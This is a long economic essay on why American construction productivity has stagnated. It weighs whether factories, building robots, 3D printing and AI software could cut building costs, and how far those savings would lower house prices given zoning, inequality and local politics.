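Past inventions have done little to make building cheaper. In *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2026) counted the homes Americans built per construction worker. The number barely changed between 1900 and 1940, rose rapidly after the Second World War and fell sharply after 1970. By their estimate, general contractors built 0.96 homes per employee in 1939 and 0.98 in 2022. Carmakers' output rose from about 4.8 cars per employee to about 25 over roughly the same period. After inflation, new homes now cost twice as much as in 1960, while cars cost 60% less.

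Potter cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that by 2010 the value produced by an hour of work had risen to 1.1 times its 1947 level in construction, 8.6 times in manufacturing and 16.1 times in farming. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that construction productivity fell by 40% between 1970 and 2000, while productivity in the whole economy doubled.

The 40% figure is probably too large because of how economists adjust for inflation. They divide spending on construction by a price index, and most construction indexes track what builders pay for labour, steel, cement and timber rather than the price of finished buildings. If all those input prices double, but builders learn to put up the same houses with 20% less of everything, spending rises to 1.6 times its old level. Dividing by the doubled index makes output appear to fall by 20%. Hours of work also fall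 by 20%, so measured productivity stays flat when it has really risen by 25%. Potter reports that Goolsbee and Syverson attribute much of the decline they found to a government index that rose much faster than other measures of construction costs.

Counting homes instead of dollars avoids the price index, but it ignores that new homes grew from about 1,500 square feet in 1975 to 2,500 in 2014, and that more construction workers now renovate old homes instead of building new ones. Potter says renovation's share of spending on home construction has roughly doubled since 1970, to nearly half. D'Amico and colleagues put the increase at 25% to 37%. After adjusting for home size and renovation, they conclude that productivity has been constant at best.

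Hours of work per square foot are probably the clearest measure of construction productivity. Building 100 square feet of house took 85 hours in 1962 and takes about 86.5 now. Today's house has more bathrooms, wastes less energy and has to withstand stronger winds and earthquakes, so roughly the same hours produce a better building. Studies of individual tasks disagree. One study of 200 tasks found that workers got faster on average between 1976 and 1998, while Potter's comparison of 40 tasks from 1954 to 2003 found no improvement.

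Stagnation fits this evidence better than a collapse. But stagnation is enough to make homes more expensive, because builders' wages have to keep up with pay in industries that do improve (the Baumol effect). Builders replaced plaster with drywall, which took less labour, and adopted power tools, ready-made roof trusses and prefabricated windows, but construction costs still rose at least as fast as inflation.

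### Small projects and small builders

The work itself cannot be what held builders back, because they improved so much between 1940 and 1970. The best-known builder of that period, Levitt & Sons, bought 1,400 acres of Long Island farmland in 1947. It divided building a house into 26 steps and gave each step to a separate team, which moved along rows of nearly identical houses. By 1948 the firm was finishing more than 35 houses a day. It sold about 17,000 houses there for an average of $7,990, or about $101,000 in 2023 dollars. Vernon estimates that methods like these cut costs by 20–30% compared with similar houses, not counting the cost of equipment such as on-site sawmills.

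Vernon thinks large developments of uniform homes died out because buyers wanted more variety. D'Amico and colleagues tested this with house prices and found that homes in large developments sold for less than 2% below similar homes nearby, so buyers don't seem to mind uniformity much. The researchers instead blame land-use rules, meaning the zoning, lot-size, review and permit requirements that govern what builders may put where.

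In their model, councils are less likely to approve larger projects. The chance that a project of b homes gets permission is (b₀/b)^ρ, where b₀ is a size certain to pass and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how strict the council is. If b₀ is 4 and ρ is one half, a 16-home project passes half the time and a 400-home project one time in ten. Developers therefore propose small projects. Their firms also stay small, because one manager can't supervise a hundred sites of two houses as easily as two sites of a hundred.

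Small firms have little reason to invest in technology. A firm that spends $1 million on a better method adds $500 to the cost of each home if it builds 2,000, but $50,000 if it builds 20.

Home-building firms are small. About 40% of the people who build new single-family homes work in firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2% in manufacturing. The largest 1% of projects supplied 24% of new homes in 2018–19, down from 37% in 1950–51. Manufacturers spend at least ten times the share of their revenue on research that construction firms do.

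D'Amico and colleagues estimated how many more homes each construction worker would build if the industry's workers were spread across small and large firms in the same proportions as manufacturing workers. They used the 2012 construction census, in which firms with 500 or more employees built over four times as many homes per employee as the smallest firms. If firm size caused the whole difference in productivity, homes per worker would rise by 119%. But some firms are large because they were efficient to begin with, so the researchers assume that size causes half of the difference. That gives a gain of 59.5%, the "approximately 60%" in their summary. If size causes a tenth of the difference, the gain is 12%.

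Even if each worker built 59.5% more homes, homes would not become cheap. Each home would take 37% less labour, and since building labour is about 32% of the price, the price would fall by 12%. If each worker built 12% more homes, the price would fall by about 3%.

The researchers had no way to measure how much of the gap firm size causes, so their figure of half is a guess. Large builders also subcontract much of their work, which may make their own employees look more productive than they are. Comparing places is a better test. Revenue per construction worker is a little over 5% lower where land-use rules are stricter by about the difference between Atlanta and San Francisco. That supports the theory, but the difference is modest.

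Atlanta has plenty of land, yet developers there buy plots of much the same size as developers elsewhere. D'Amico and colleagues use this to show that a shortage of land did not shrink the projects. But Atlanta's rules are also looser than San Francisco's, so looser rules might not be enough to bring back building on Levitt's scale. Potter adds that construction costs in many other countries have followed similar trends. Land-use rules probably explain part of the stagnation, and the rest may come from the nature of construction work.

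### Why factories have not solved it

Another way to raise productivity is to move the work into factories. Katerra, an American startup founded in 2015, spent more than $2 billion trying, most of it from the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, according to Construction Dive. It first planned to buy building products in bulk and sell them to developers. The developers' architects preferred products they already knew, so Katerra began designing and constructing whole buildings with its own products, according to the journal Buildings & Cities. It went bankrupt in 2021 and sold its factory in Spokane, Washington, for $50 million. Architect's *Katerra’s $2 Billion Legacy* partly blames the company's leaders, most of whom came from outside the building industry.

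Potter, a former Katerra engineer, thinks experienced managers would have faced most of the same problems. A factory has to divide a building into pieces that fit on a truck and are strong enough to survive the journey. Workers then have to join the pieces on site. These steps add costs that ordinary builders don't have.

Trucking is expensive enough that a home factory can usually sell only within about a day's drive. Americans buy around 15 million cars a year but only about a million new single-family homes, and each factory can reach just a fraction of those buyers. It also can't make one standard home for all of them, because the United States has about 20,000 authorities that issue building permits, with different requirements, and soil, temperature, wind and earthquake risk vary too.

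Manufactured homes, formerly called mobile homes, avoid some of this because they follow a single federal building code instead of local ones and leave the factory nearly finished. They usually cost much less per square foot than homes built on site, although part of the difference comes from their smaller size and plainer finishes. Transport still limits them, and according to Potter, they come from dozens of factories that each serve a small surrounding area.

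Newer firms are trying again with robots in the factory. MIT News' *Robotically built homes going up faster and with less expense* links to a July 2026 television report on Reframe Systems, which used robots to make a residential building in Somerville, Massachusetts. Any factory savings would still have to exceed the cost of transporting the pieces to the site and joining them.

### Robots on building sites

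Most robots on building sites today measure and mark. In BuiltWorlds' *2026 Equipment & Robotics* (2026), a survey of contractors, none said robots were a standard part of their work. Sixteen percent used them regularly across projects and 19% selectively. The main uses were layout (marking on the floor where walls and pipes will go), at 45%, and scanning finished work, at 35%. No other use was above 6%. When asked why they used robots, 39% mentioned accuracy and only 16% mentioned lower costs.

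Headline figures for adoption are much higher because they include trials. BuiltWorlds (2026) also reported that 79% of contractors used robots to some degree this year, up from 29% in 2025, but the 79% includes the 32% who had piloted one on at least one site. The 2025 figure is in doubt, since Building Design+Construction's *Contractors increasingly view construction robotics favorably* gave 46% for that year, down from 65% the year before. Swings this large probably come from changes in the question or in who answered it.

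A few machines do physical work. Some large contractors use Canvas, a robot that finishes drywall. Obando (2026) reported in *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* that excavators with no operator were digging on infrastructure projects for two construction companies. Thibault (2026) reported in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* that SoftBank had invested in the field again, backing a $200 million investment in Gravis Robotics, which automates heavy machinery. Digging suits machines because it is repetitive and happens before other trades fill the site. But it is only part of the 10% of a house's construction cost that goes on excavation and concrete.

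The robots in Altman's and Vernon's scenarios, which can do any trade, have not arrived. *Perception-and-action system for humanoid robot task execution in construction (2026)*, a paper from August, notes that no humanoid robots were working on construction sites. Researchers are still studying how robots can find their way around active sites, and one such study, *CORNAV* (2026), relied on a building company for the loan of a humanoid and access to a site.

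### Printed houses

Concrete printers have had more publicity than any other building robot. A nozzle on a crane or robotic arm follows a digital design and lays down walls in layers, while two or three workers tend it. Companies have claimed that printing cuts the cost of a house by 20–30%. Boisseau (2025) doubted this in *Big print job*, an investigation for the University of Florida's business school, because the framing, drywall and other work that printing replaces make up only about 20% of the cost, so even free printed walls would save only about 20%.

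Boisseau followed up on more than a dozen announced projects and found that many had never started or had been long delayed. One company tore down Iowa's first 3D-printed house after it cracked and failed a strength test. Habitat for Humanity expected its printed house in Melbourne, Florida, to cost about $250,000, roughly the same as an ordinary one. The founder of the company that printed Florida's first such house said printing was not yet cheaper than concrete block. Few companies publish their costs, so these cases may not be typical, but they are better evidence than companies' claims.

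Printing has since grown without producing a clear saving. In July 2026, *Robots build one of world’s largest printed neighbourhoods* (Quirke, 2026) described a development of 106 homes in Salida, Colorado, 65 of them printed by two robotic systems. The printing company's founder promised that the homes would not cost buyers more, a much smaller claim than a 20–30% saving.

ICON (2026), the largest American company in the field, is now selling its printer to other builders. It aims for walls at about $20 per square foot, 40% below the usual cost, but these figures are engineering targets and internal projections, according to a footnote in the announcement. Meeting the target on walls that make up 20% of construction cost would save about $34,000 on the average home in the NAHB survey, or 5% of the price.

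The Real Deal's *Icon opens 3D home printing tech to outside builders* (2026) prices the printer at about $899,000, with materials, designs and yearly software fees extra. The machine alone would cost a builder about $9,000 per home over 100 homes, or $90,000 per home over ten. Most American builders are too small to keep such a machine in regular use, the obstacle D'Amico and colleagues describe.

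### AI without robots

Software needs no new machinery on site, so it could spread faster. *Suffolk, MIT detail where AI can shave costs and schedules in construction* (Thibault, 2026) reports an analysis by the contractor Suffolk and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which estimated that six uses of AI together could cut a project's cost by 17–20% and its schedule by 22–25%. Contractors have barely begun to test these estimates of what is possible. *AI for Contractors* (Dodge, 2026), based on a survey of 235 American contractors in autumn 2025, describes adoption as still in its early stages.

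Design and engineering are too small a part of a house's cost to provide savings of this size. Most of the savings would have to come from fewer mistakes, less waste and less waiting. These may be easier to achieve on a hospital, with hundreds of subcontractors, than on a single house, though building a house involves plenty of waiting too. Boisseau reports that an American house took more than ten months to build on average in 2023.

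### What cheap robot labour would save

Most of the obstacles Potter describes apply to machines that need buildings designed around them. A robot that could use ordinary tools would not need identical houses or a factory within a day's drive. The savings from mass production would come from making millions of identical robots. Potter accepts that cheap robots could in theory greatly reduce building costs.

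With construction at 60% of the price, labour at half of that and wages down by 80%, the saving that Vernon rounds to 25% is exactly 24%, and it counts only work on the building site. Robots could make materials cheaper too. If a fraction m of what builders pay for materials goes on wages somewhere in the supply chain, and those wages also fall by 80%, the saving becomes

0.6 × 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5m).

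| Share of materials cost that is wages (m) | Saving on the price of a home |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24% |
| 25% | 30% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 100% | 48% |

Samuels and Senel found that about half of what Americans spend on all goods and services goes to labour somewhere along the supply chain. If the share is similar for building materials, the saving would cut the price of an average new home by about 36%, from $499,000 to about $319,000. That is a large fall, but in a 2021 essay Altman imagined housing halving in price every two years.

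The 80% cut may be hard to reach. At 86.5 hours per 100 square feet, the average home in the NAHB survey takes about 2,290 hours of labour to build. If labour is half the construction cost, it costs about $93 an hour, far more than most tradespeople earn. Much of the $93 must cover subcontractors' insurance, vans, office staff, profit and time lost between jobs. A robot carpenter would eliminate the wage but not all of these other costs. AI could do much of the office work, probably sooner than robots could do the carpentry.

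Speed would bring further savings. In the early 1980s, teams in a competition built a wooden house that met the building code in under three hours, without prefabricated parts. They had planned it for months, and many workers stood waiting for their few minutes of work. Ordinary houses take months because crews go home at night and each trade waits for the one before it. Vernon calculates that 100 robots, which can switch trades and work through the night, could build most houses in a day. That agrees with the 2,290 hours, since 100 robots working for 24 hours provide 2,400. Robots as slow as the Physical Intelligence robot, which works at a quarter to a tenth of human speed, would take four to ten days.

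A house built in a week would need almost no construction loan, which would save most of the 1.5% of the price that goes to financing. If faster building also halved the builder's overhead, the total saving would be about 4% of the price. Some delays would remain, because customers change their minds and inspectors have to visit. Vernon suggests that inspectors could watch video from the robots instead, and expects builders with idle crews to press cities for quicker permits.

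Vernon also predicts that permit fees will grow to more than 10% of the cost of a home as everything else gets cheaper. These figures make that unlikely. Fees in the NAHB survey total $20,267, including permits, impact charges, and water and sewer. With the largest saving in the table, 48%, the average home in the survey would cost about $346,000, and fees would be about 6% of that. For fees to reach 10%, the price would have to fall to about $203,000, including an unchanged $91,057 for the lot.

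## Whether cheaper building would lower prices where homes are scarce

If robots halved the cost of building a home, the price of a new home would fall by a third in some cities and barely change in others. Two hypothetical cities illustrate why.

In the open city, anyone who buys a plot may build on it, and farmland is for sale at the edge of town. A new home costs $300,000, including $195,000 (65%) for construction. In the capped city, the council allows a fixed number of homes, and people with well-paid jobs compete for them. A new home there costs $1.2 million, including only $300,000 for construction.

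If building costs halve, a builder in the open city saves $97,500 on each home. Competition among builders would then lower the price from $300,000 to about $202,500. Cheaper homes would also attract newcomers, who might push up land prices and make the fall slightly smaller.

A builder in the capped city saves $150,000. But the cap leaves supply and demand unchanged, so new homes still sell for $1.2 million. Builders compete for plots with permission to build, and the $150,000 goes to the owners of those plots. People who already rent or own a flat in the city gain nothing.

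Buyers of new homes might gain a little, because a cap on the number of homes doesn't stop builders from making them larger or better finished. The extra space would cost half as much to build as before.

### Cities in between

Most real cities allow some building, though less than buyers would pay for. In those cities, the split of the saving from cheaper building depends on two numbers. The housing supply elasticity, S, is the percentage by which the number of homes rises when the price rises by 1%. D is the percentage by which the number of homes people want rises when the price falls by 1%.

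Suppose the capped city loosens its rules and the price falls by x dollars. Builders keep the remaining $150,000 − x on each home. Buyers want more homes in proportion to D × x, and builders supply more in proportion to S × ($150,000 − x). The two increases match when

x = $150,000 × S / (S + D).

The table uses D = 1. Its last column adds another possible effect of AI, in which newly rich workers increase the number of homes people want at any given price by 10%. This raises the price by 10% / (S + D).

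| Supply elasticity (S) | Buyers' share of the saving | Price after the saving | Price if demand also rises by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $1,200,000 | $1,320,000 |
| 0.25 | 20% | $1,170,000 | $1,266,000 |
| 1 | 50% | $1,125,000 | $1,185,000 |
| 4 | 80% | $1,080,000 | $1,104,000 |
| No limit | 100% | $1,050,000 | $1,050,000 |

When S is 0.25, the new wealth raises the price by more than cheaper building lowers it. Even if buyers got the whole saving from halving building costs, the home would be only 12.5% cheaper, because building is a quarter of its price.

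Cheaper building may have no effect at first in a shrinking city. If old houses there sell for $150,000 and a new one costs $250,000, nobody builds. If construction makes up $162,500 of that $250,000, halving it lowers the total to about $169,000, still too expensive to compete with the old houses.

Elsewhere, a council may have approved projects that would lose money. If a flat would cost $950,000 to build, including the land, and would sell for $900,000, the site stays empty. Cutting the cost by $150,000 would make the project profitable, and the new flats would hold down prices nearby. Cheaper building would keep helping such a city until it ran out of approved sites.

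### Building costs and prices since 1950

Potter and Syverson's *Building Costs and House Prices* (2025) finds that American house prices have risen faster than building costs since 1975. It compares cost estimates that RSMeans sells to builders, which exclude land, with two price indexes that track repeat sales of the same homes. The gap since 1975 is over 60% on the federal index and 80% on the Shiller index, but only 10% to 25% when measured from 1950.

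They also asked whether prices rose fastest in the cities where building costs rose fastest. In the late 1970s, differences in cost growth accounted for 64% of the differences in price growth, though they had data for only 13 cities. In the 1980s, with more than 100 cities, the share was 18% and then 33%. Since 1995, with 178 cities, it has been between 0% and 4% in every period.

Building costs better explain how new-home prices differ between places at a given time. In 2024, differences in building cost per square foot accounted for 59% of the differences in new-home prices across 74 metropolitan areas. Still, new homes in Miami cost 98% more than local building costs would predict, while those in Chicago cost 48% less.

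This is weaker evidence about robots than it first appears. Building costs in different cities have typically grown within a percentage point a year of each other, while price growth has varied by two to four points. Everything else that moves prices could easily hide the effect of such small differences in cost. Robots would cut costs by far more and in every city at once, and nothing like that has happened in America since the records began. The saving would probably still reach buyers in places that resemble the open city. Many places do, since building costs have risen faster than prices in 33 of the 128 cities with data from 1980.

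Robots could also save more per home in expensive cities, because their cost wouldn't have to cover a worker's rent. The cost of assembling a building varies much more between cities than the cost of materials, and Potter and Syverson suspect this is partly because builders need higher wages where housing is expensive.

### Permits that stopped responding to prices

Gyourko says banks generally won't lend a middle-class family enough to buy a home that costs four times its yearly income. He blames restrictions on building for the rise in home prices relative to incomes. By 2000, homes in the median neighbourhoods of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco cost well over four times yearly income, and by 2024 so did those in the median neighbourhoods of Phoenix, Orlando, Las Vegas and Miami.

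If builders can add homes freely, a year of rising prices should lead to more permits the next year. Gyourko tested this by plotting each year's price growth against the following year's permits for single-family homes, from the early 1980s to 2024. Miami's builders used to respond strongly, taking out 20,000 to 25,000 permits in good years. They have not taken out 10,000 in any year since 2006, although real prices there have risen by 189% since 2000. In Phoenix, permits are at about half their 2003 peak, and in Boston they have stayed at or below 5,000 a year for two decades, a third of their mid-1980s level.

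Dallas is the exception. Its builders have taken out about 50,000 permits a year since 2020, close to their record, and its median price-to-income ratio is 3.54. Gyourko concludes that councils around Miami, Phoenix and Atlanta chose to restrict building. He doubts that the 2008 financial crisis, which bankrupted many building firms, explains the low permits there, because the industry recovered fully in Texas.

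The permit counts leave out blocks of flats, so they overstate the decline wherever builders have switched from houses to flats. They also don't measure the rules themselves, which has been hard because thousands of councils each write their own.

In *The Costs of Housing Regulation*, Bartik, Gupta and Milo (2026) used AI to read the zoning codes of more than 5,800 municipalities. For each question, such as the smallest legal lot size, their software found the relevant passages and a language model answered from them. They checked the results against a Massachusetts study in which people read the codes. The AI got 96% of yes-or-no questions right, and its numerical answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the correct ones.

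The codes differed in two main ways, whereas earlier researchers had mostly ranked places on a single scale from lax to strict. Dense central cities, which have high prices and a lot of construction, tend to let developers build but demand something in return, such as a number of cheaper flats. Large minimum lot sizes and slow approvals are more common in affluent suburbs, where prices are also high but there is little construction. About 17% of the municipalities' minimum lot sizes for single-family homes exceed 10,000 square feet, and 7% exceed half an acre.

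If building costs halved, landowners in the suburbs would probably collect most of the saving, as in the capped city. A central city could ask developers for more cheap flats because their projects had become more profitable, so the tenants of those flats would probably get some of the saving.

### The case that rules are not the main cause

A growing number of economists doubt that land-use rules explain why housing is so expensive. Louie, Mondragon and Wieland argued that supply constraints do not account for the differences between American cities. Buchholz, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) cite this and other studies in *Inequality, not regulation, drives America's housing affordability crisis*, a working paper from the London School of Economics. These studies found that when demand rises, prices and building respond similarly in cities rated constrained on the usual indexes and in those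 rated unconstrained.

*Quality, Inequality and Understanding Housing Markets* (Louie, Mondragon and colleagues, 2026), by the same three economists and Rami Najjar, challenges a common way of identifying supply constraints. Economists often conclude that rules are holding back supply when homes sell for far more than they cost to build. The capped city, where land and permission make up three-quarters of the price, seems clearly constrained by that test.

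However, a large gap between the price of a home and its building cost can appear without any rules limiting construction. Suppose a flat costs $300,000 to build on the ground floor of a tower, and the cost rises steadily to $600,000 on the tenth floor. If flats sell for $600,000, builders stop at the tenth floor. The average flat costs $450,000 to build, and the landowner gets the other $150,000, or 25% of the price. If richer buyers move in and flats sell for $900,000, builders add floors until a flat on the top floor costs $900,000 to build. The average building cost rises to $600,000, and land's share of the price rises to 33%.

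A better test is to compare the price with the cost of adding one more floor. In this example, the two are always equal. If the price is far above the cost, something other than cost is stopping builders from adding the floor, probably a lack of permission.

Louie and colleagues also argue that housing has no single supply, because homes differ in quality, including size, finishes and location. In a simplified version of their model, a poorer household earns $50,000 a year and a richer one earns $150,000. Builders can supply any number of basic homes at $10,000 a year each, and each household spends a quarter of the income it has left after paying for a basic home on quality. The poorer household therefore pays $20,000 a year for housing and the richer one $45,000.

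If the richer household's income doubles, its housing bill rises to $82,500. If the price of quality must rise by 1% for its supply to rise by 1%, quality becomes 35% more expensive, and the poorer household gets 26% less of it for the same $20,000. Average spending on housing rises by 58%, while the number of homes stays the same. This city could add basic homes without limit, but an economist who looked only at prices and the number of homes would conclude that it couldn't build.

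The model shows how the usual measurements can mislead, but it is not evidence that San Francisco can add basic homes without limit, because it assumes this.

Buchholz and colleagues argue more broadly that inequality has driven up prices. College graduates with fast-growing pay have gathered in the largest cities, where they compete for homes with people whose wages have stagnated for decades. Prices follow average income, so they rise faster than many workers' pay.

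They also doubt that more building would help quickly. One study they cite found that when San Francisco lost 6% of its rental homes, rents rose by 5.1%, or 0.85% for each 1% of homes lost. A German study, which used bad weather to identify building delays, found that prices changed by only 0.19% for each 1% change in the number of homes. Cutting rents by 20% would take about 24% more homes at the San Francisco figure, while at the German figure the number of homes would have to more than double. If a city added 1.5% to its housing each year and demand stayed the same, that would take 14 years in the first case and 48 in the second. Their own simulation also finds that a dramatic increase in building would take decades to make expensive cities widely affordable.

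New homes mostly go to better-off households, and poorer households benefit when older homes pass down to them, a process economists call filtering. One estimate is that the income of tenants moving into a rental home falls by about 2.5% for each year the home ages. At that rate, a flat whose first tenants earn $100,000 would after twenty years go to tenants earning about $60,000. For owner-occupied homes, the decline is only 0.5% a year. In San Francisco, Los Angeles and several other expensive cities, older homes have instead been passing to richer people.

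They cite a finding that no major American urban area added households faster than homes between 2000 and 2020, but this piece of evidence is weak. People who can't afford their own home share one or leave the area, and neither choice adds a household, so the comparison would look much the same in a severe shortage.

*Is Every Metropolitan Area Actually Short on Housing?* (Pendall and Freemark, Urban Institute, 2026) challenges the idea that the housing shortage is universal. Price data support that doubt, with real prices in Cleveland up only 12% since 2000. Detroit builds little because few people are moving there. These examples are not evidence against a shortage in San Francisco or Miami.

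Recent rents are good evidence that building more homes lowers rents. Builders finished over 600,000 new flats in 2024, the most in any year since 1986, according to McBride's *Asking Rents have Bottomed* (2026). Apartment List's *National Rent Report* shows that American rents fell by 0.8% in 2023, 0.5% in 2024 and 1.2% in 2025. They fell even though building costs had been rising by about 6% a year. In November 2026, rents were still lower than a year before in San Antonio, Las Vegas and Houston, where new supply was outpacing demand, according to CoStar Group's *Apartments.com Releases Multifamily Rent Growth Report for November 2026* (2026).

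These falls were small, which supports Buchholz and colleagues' view that building helps slowly. Gyourko's permit counts are harder for them to explain, because if builders respond to demand in much the same way everywhere, Miami should not have stopped building houses while Dallas carried on. But researchers still dispute how much of the price gap between cities comes from rules and how much from where rich people choose to live. Part of the disagreement may come from indexes that give each place a single score for how strict its rules are. Such a score lumps together cities that bargain with developers and suburbs that keep them out, which would make rules look less important than they are.

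If supply responds equally well everywhere, savings from building with robots would reach buyers in San Francisco as they would in Dallas. In the model with two households, halving the cost of a basic home to $5,000 cuts the poorer household's bill from $20,000 to $16,250. Cheaper building would help buyers least if the economists who blame land-use rules are right.

### San Francisco in 2025 and 2026

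San Francisco has recently gained a lot of AI wealth but built very little housing. Companies based in the city received 60% of American venture capital for AI from 2023 to 2025, according to *AI's Role in San Francisco's Economic Recovery* (Egan, 2026), a talk by the city's chief economist. The Bay Area took in $405.5 billion of venture capital in those years, about three times as much as in the dot-com boom of 1997 to 2000, after inflation. But the city lost 17,900 tech jobs over the same period, whereas it gained about 17,000 in the dot-com boom. Older tech companies were shrinking, and AI companies employ few people relative to the money they raise.

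Rents rose sharply even without job growth. They increased by 6.1% across the San Francisco metropolitan area in 2025, the fastest rate in the country, according to CoStar's *San Francisco multifamily rent growth resumed positive trajectory in December* (2026). Asking rents in the city rose by 14% between March and July 2026, according to the San Francisco Controller's Office's *Status of the San Francisco Economy* (2026). Home prices were growing at double-digit rates in the city while they fell across California.

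Estimates of the yearly rent increase in San Francisco vary. Apartment List's *San Francisco Rent Report* (2026) put it at 16.9% in June, with a median rent of $3,446, two and a half times the national figure. In September, Mayor Daniel Lurie declared a "rent emergency" and said rents had risen by more than 25% in a year, according to ABC7 San Francisco. CoStar Group put the increase at 12.9% in November, still far higher than in any other large market.

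All these figures describe flats on offer to new tenants. The law limits rent increases for many sitting tenants, but landlords can charge any rent for an empty flat, which gives them a reason to want tenants out. Alvarado (2026), in *SF's AI Housing Crisis Is Breaking The Rules of Econ 101*, reported that eviction notices for nuisance rose by 41% in the year to February. Tenant groups told Alvarado that the city should build more subsidised homes instead of expensive ones.

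Egan attributes the spike to fast-growing demand meeting the city's "chronic supply rigidities". By June, the Controller's Office had seen no sustained rise in the number of homes the city authorised. This is what one would expect in a city that caps building, but it doesn't prove that the cap is the cause, because the sharpest increases were only a few months old and developers need longer than that to buy a site and design a building.

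Cost may also be part of the reason. In February, the Controller's Office noted that rents, adjusted for inflation, were still below their 2019 level, while building costs in American cities rose by about 28% between 2020 and 2024. Projects that were profitable in 2019 may therefore no longer be. Pro-housing groups say rents must rise to make building profitable again, according to Mission Local (2026), and the Controller's Office repeatedly called rising rents a "bright spot", although they hurt tenants, who are nearly two-thirds of the city.

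Cheaper building would be a much better way to get stalled projects moving than higher prices. A $150,000 cut in the cost of building a flat helps a developer as much as a $150,000 rise in its price, and tenants don't pay for it. How far this would bring down San Francisco's rents depends on how many sites have planning permission but would be unprofitable to build on, and there is no good count of them. Once developers had used those sites, any further saving would go to landowners unless the city allowed more building.

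The pressure on rents eases quickly with distance from the city. In June, rents were up 16.9% in the city and 6.3% across the metropolitan area, but down 1.7% in Hayward, on the other side of the bay.

### Ways around the limit

If a city won't allow more homes, people could live somewhere else and still reach what they want from it. The oldest way to make this possible is to build outward. After the Second World War, the American government helped millions of veterans buy homes with little or no deposit. Builders such as Levitt had farmland to build on and could get permission quickly, so the extra demand mostly produced more houses. In a city that allowed no more homes, it would have pushed prices up.

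Dallas still grows outward. Gyourko suggests that the federal government could sell desert land on the edge of Las Vegas to buyers who agree to build homes on it, but most federal land is too far from jobs to be useful for housing. Cheap robots would make outward growth more attractive, because building is most of the cost of a home on cheap land. Councils on the edge of the city would still have to agree, and many of the large minimum lot sizes that Bartik and colleagues found are in suburbs.

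Self-driving cars could bring more land within reach by making long commutes less of a chore. Someone willing to commute for 30 minutes at 30 miles an hour can live up to 15 miles from work. If the same person would spend 45 minutes in a self-driving car, the distance grows to 22.5 miles, and the area where they could live becomes 2.25 times as large. But longer trips put more cars on the road. If that slowed traffic by a fifth, the area would be only 1.44 times the original. The gain would be smaller in San Francisco, because water covers much of the surrounding area and rush-hour traffic was already 4% slower in spring 2026 than in 2019.

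Remote work removes the commute, and many people tried it during the pandemic. San Francisco's rents fell, and more than 30% of its office space was still vacant in mid-2026. Even so, the city now has the highest rents of America's 100 largest cities, because AI companies and their staff have gathered there. Between 2020 and 2024, prices rose fastest relative to building costs in places such as Miami, Knoxville in Tennessee and Savannah in Georgia. One possible explanation is that people took big-city salaries to cheaper places, although Potter and Syverson didn't test it. If it is right, remote work moved part of the housing shortage to other cities, because homebuilding in some of them couldn't keep up either.

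Robots might also build new cities on cheap land, but getting people to move there would be difficult. People pay San Francisco rents to be near particular employers, investors and friends, and no one has much reason to leave before the others do. A new city might work best for people who don't need a job nearby, such as pensioners.

If machines eventually did nearly all paid work, almost no one would need to live near a job. People could leave San Francisco without losing a salary, and its rents might fall without any new construction. But many would move to coasts, places with mild weather or towns near their families, and those places would then face the same demand for homes that San Francisco does now.

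## Whether local politics would allow more building

Cheaper building would help buyers least in the places with the strictest rules, so much depends on whether those places would loosen them. Zoning rules do change. Los Angeles cut the number of homes its zoning allowed by 60% between 1960 and 1990, according to *YIMBYs already have a bold vision for solving the housing crisis* (Yglesias, 2026). (YIMBY, short for "yes in my backyard", is a movement for more building.) Councils can also loosen their rules, but many of the people who would gain can't vote in those places.

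### Who decides

In the United States, states have the power to regulate building, and most hand it to local governments. Gyourko thinks this biases decisions towards refusal. A new block of flats immediately brings its neighbours noise, traffic and a changed view. The benefits come later, and many go to people elsewhere in the region or to outsiders who would move in but whose interests the council doesn't have to consider.

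Even tenants who would benefit from new housing and can vote locally have little reason to attend hearings. Suppose a region has 500,000 rental homes at $3,000 a month, and a developer proposes 50 more. If rents fall by 0.85% for each 1% of homes added, as the San Francisco estimate implies, each tenant saves about 25 cents a month. Together they save about $1.5 million a year, but few would spend an evening at a council hearing to save 25 cents a month.

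Many American zoning codes are so restrictive that a typical project needs an exception or a rezoning, which requires a slow and uncertain review. The alternative is building by right, where a project that follows the written rules gets its permit automatically. Gyourko offers Japan, which has 12 national zoning categories, as a model. Places there commonly allow several kinds of housing by right and limit how much of each kind developers can build.

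Moving housing decisions to a larger area seems to make policy more favourable to building. In an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can housing policy overcome lousy folk economic thinking?*, the law professor Christopher Elmendorf cited some evidence that this happens after municipalities merge, because the people who bear the local burdens of building then make up a smaller share of the voters.

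### Why residents object

The best-known explanation for local opposition to new housing, from the economist William Fischel, is that homeowners vote to protect the value of their homes. Nall, Elmendorf and Oklobdzija (2024), in *Folk Economics and the Persistence of Political Opposition to New Housing*, tested this with three online surveys of American adults in cities and suburbs, half of them owners and half renters. They asked whether people wanted home prices and rents in their own city to rise, fall or stay the same.

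About 85% of renters and 55–60% of homeowners wanted housing prices to fall. Only about 12% of owners wanted them to rise. Owners may have answered this way to avoid looking greedy, and they would probably have answered differently about their own house. Even so, most of them probably don't think about housing policy mainly as investors.

A simpler explanation is that people dislike change near their homes. Construction blocks roads, and a tall building changes a street that residents are attached to. Elmendorf and two colleagues found that people were, on average, more opposed to a new five-storey office building in their neighbourhood than to a five-storey block of flats. Offices bring no new residents, which suggests that much of the objection is to the building itself. Attitudes to race also correlate with opposition to flats, though less strongly than people's stated taste in buildings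 does.

Councils also have a financial motive to keep out cheap homes. Baum-Snow and Duranton (2025), in *Housing Supply and Housing Affordability*, point out that the same local governments write the zoning rules, provide schools and police, and collect the property taxes that fund them. Suppose a suburb spends $8,000 a year per household and taxes property at 1%. The owner of a $1.2 million house pays $12,000, which is $4,000 more than the suburb spends on that household. The owner of a $400,000 flat pays $4,000, and other taxpayers cover the rest. The suburb can avoid this shortfall by setting a one-acre minimum lot size, which keeps such flats out. Robots could strengthen the motive by making homes cheaper, because cheaper homes would bring in less tax while the children in them would need just as much schooling.

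The last explanation is that most people don't expect more homes to lower prices. Nall and colleagues asked respondents how a 10% increase in the region's homes over five years would affect prices and rents. Between a third and a half expected them to rise, and only a quarter to a third expected them to fall. Owners and renters gave similar answers. Yet about 85% knew that a shortage of new cars makes used cars more expensive.

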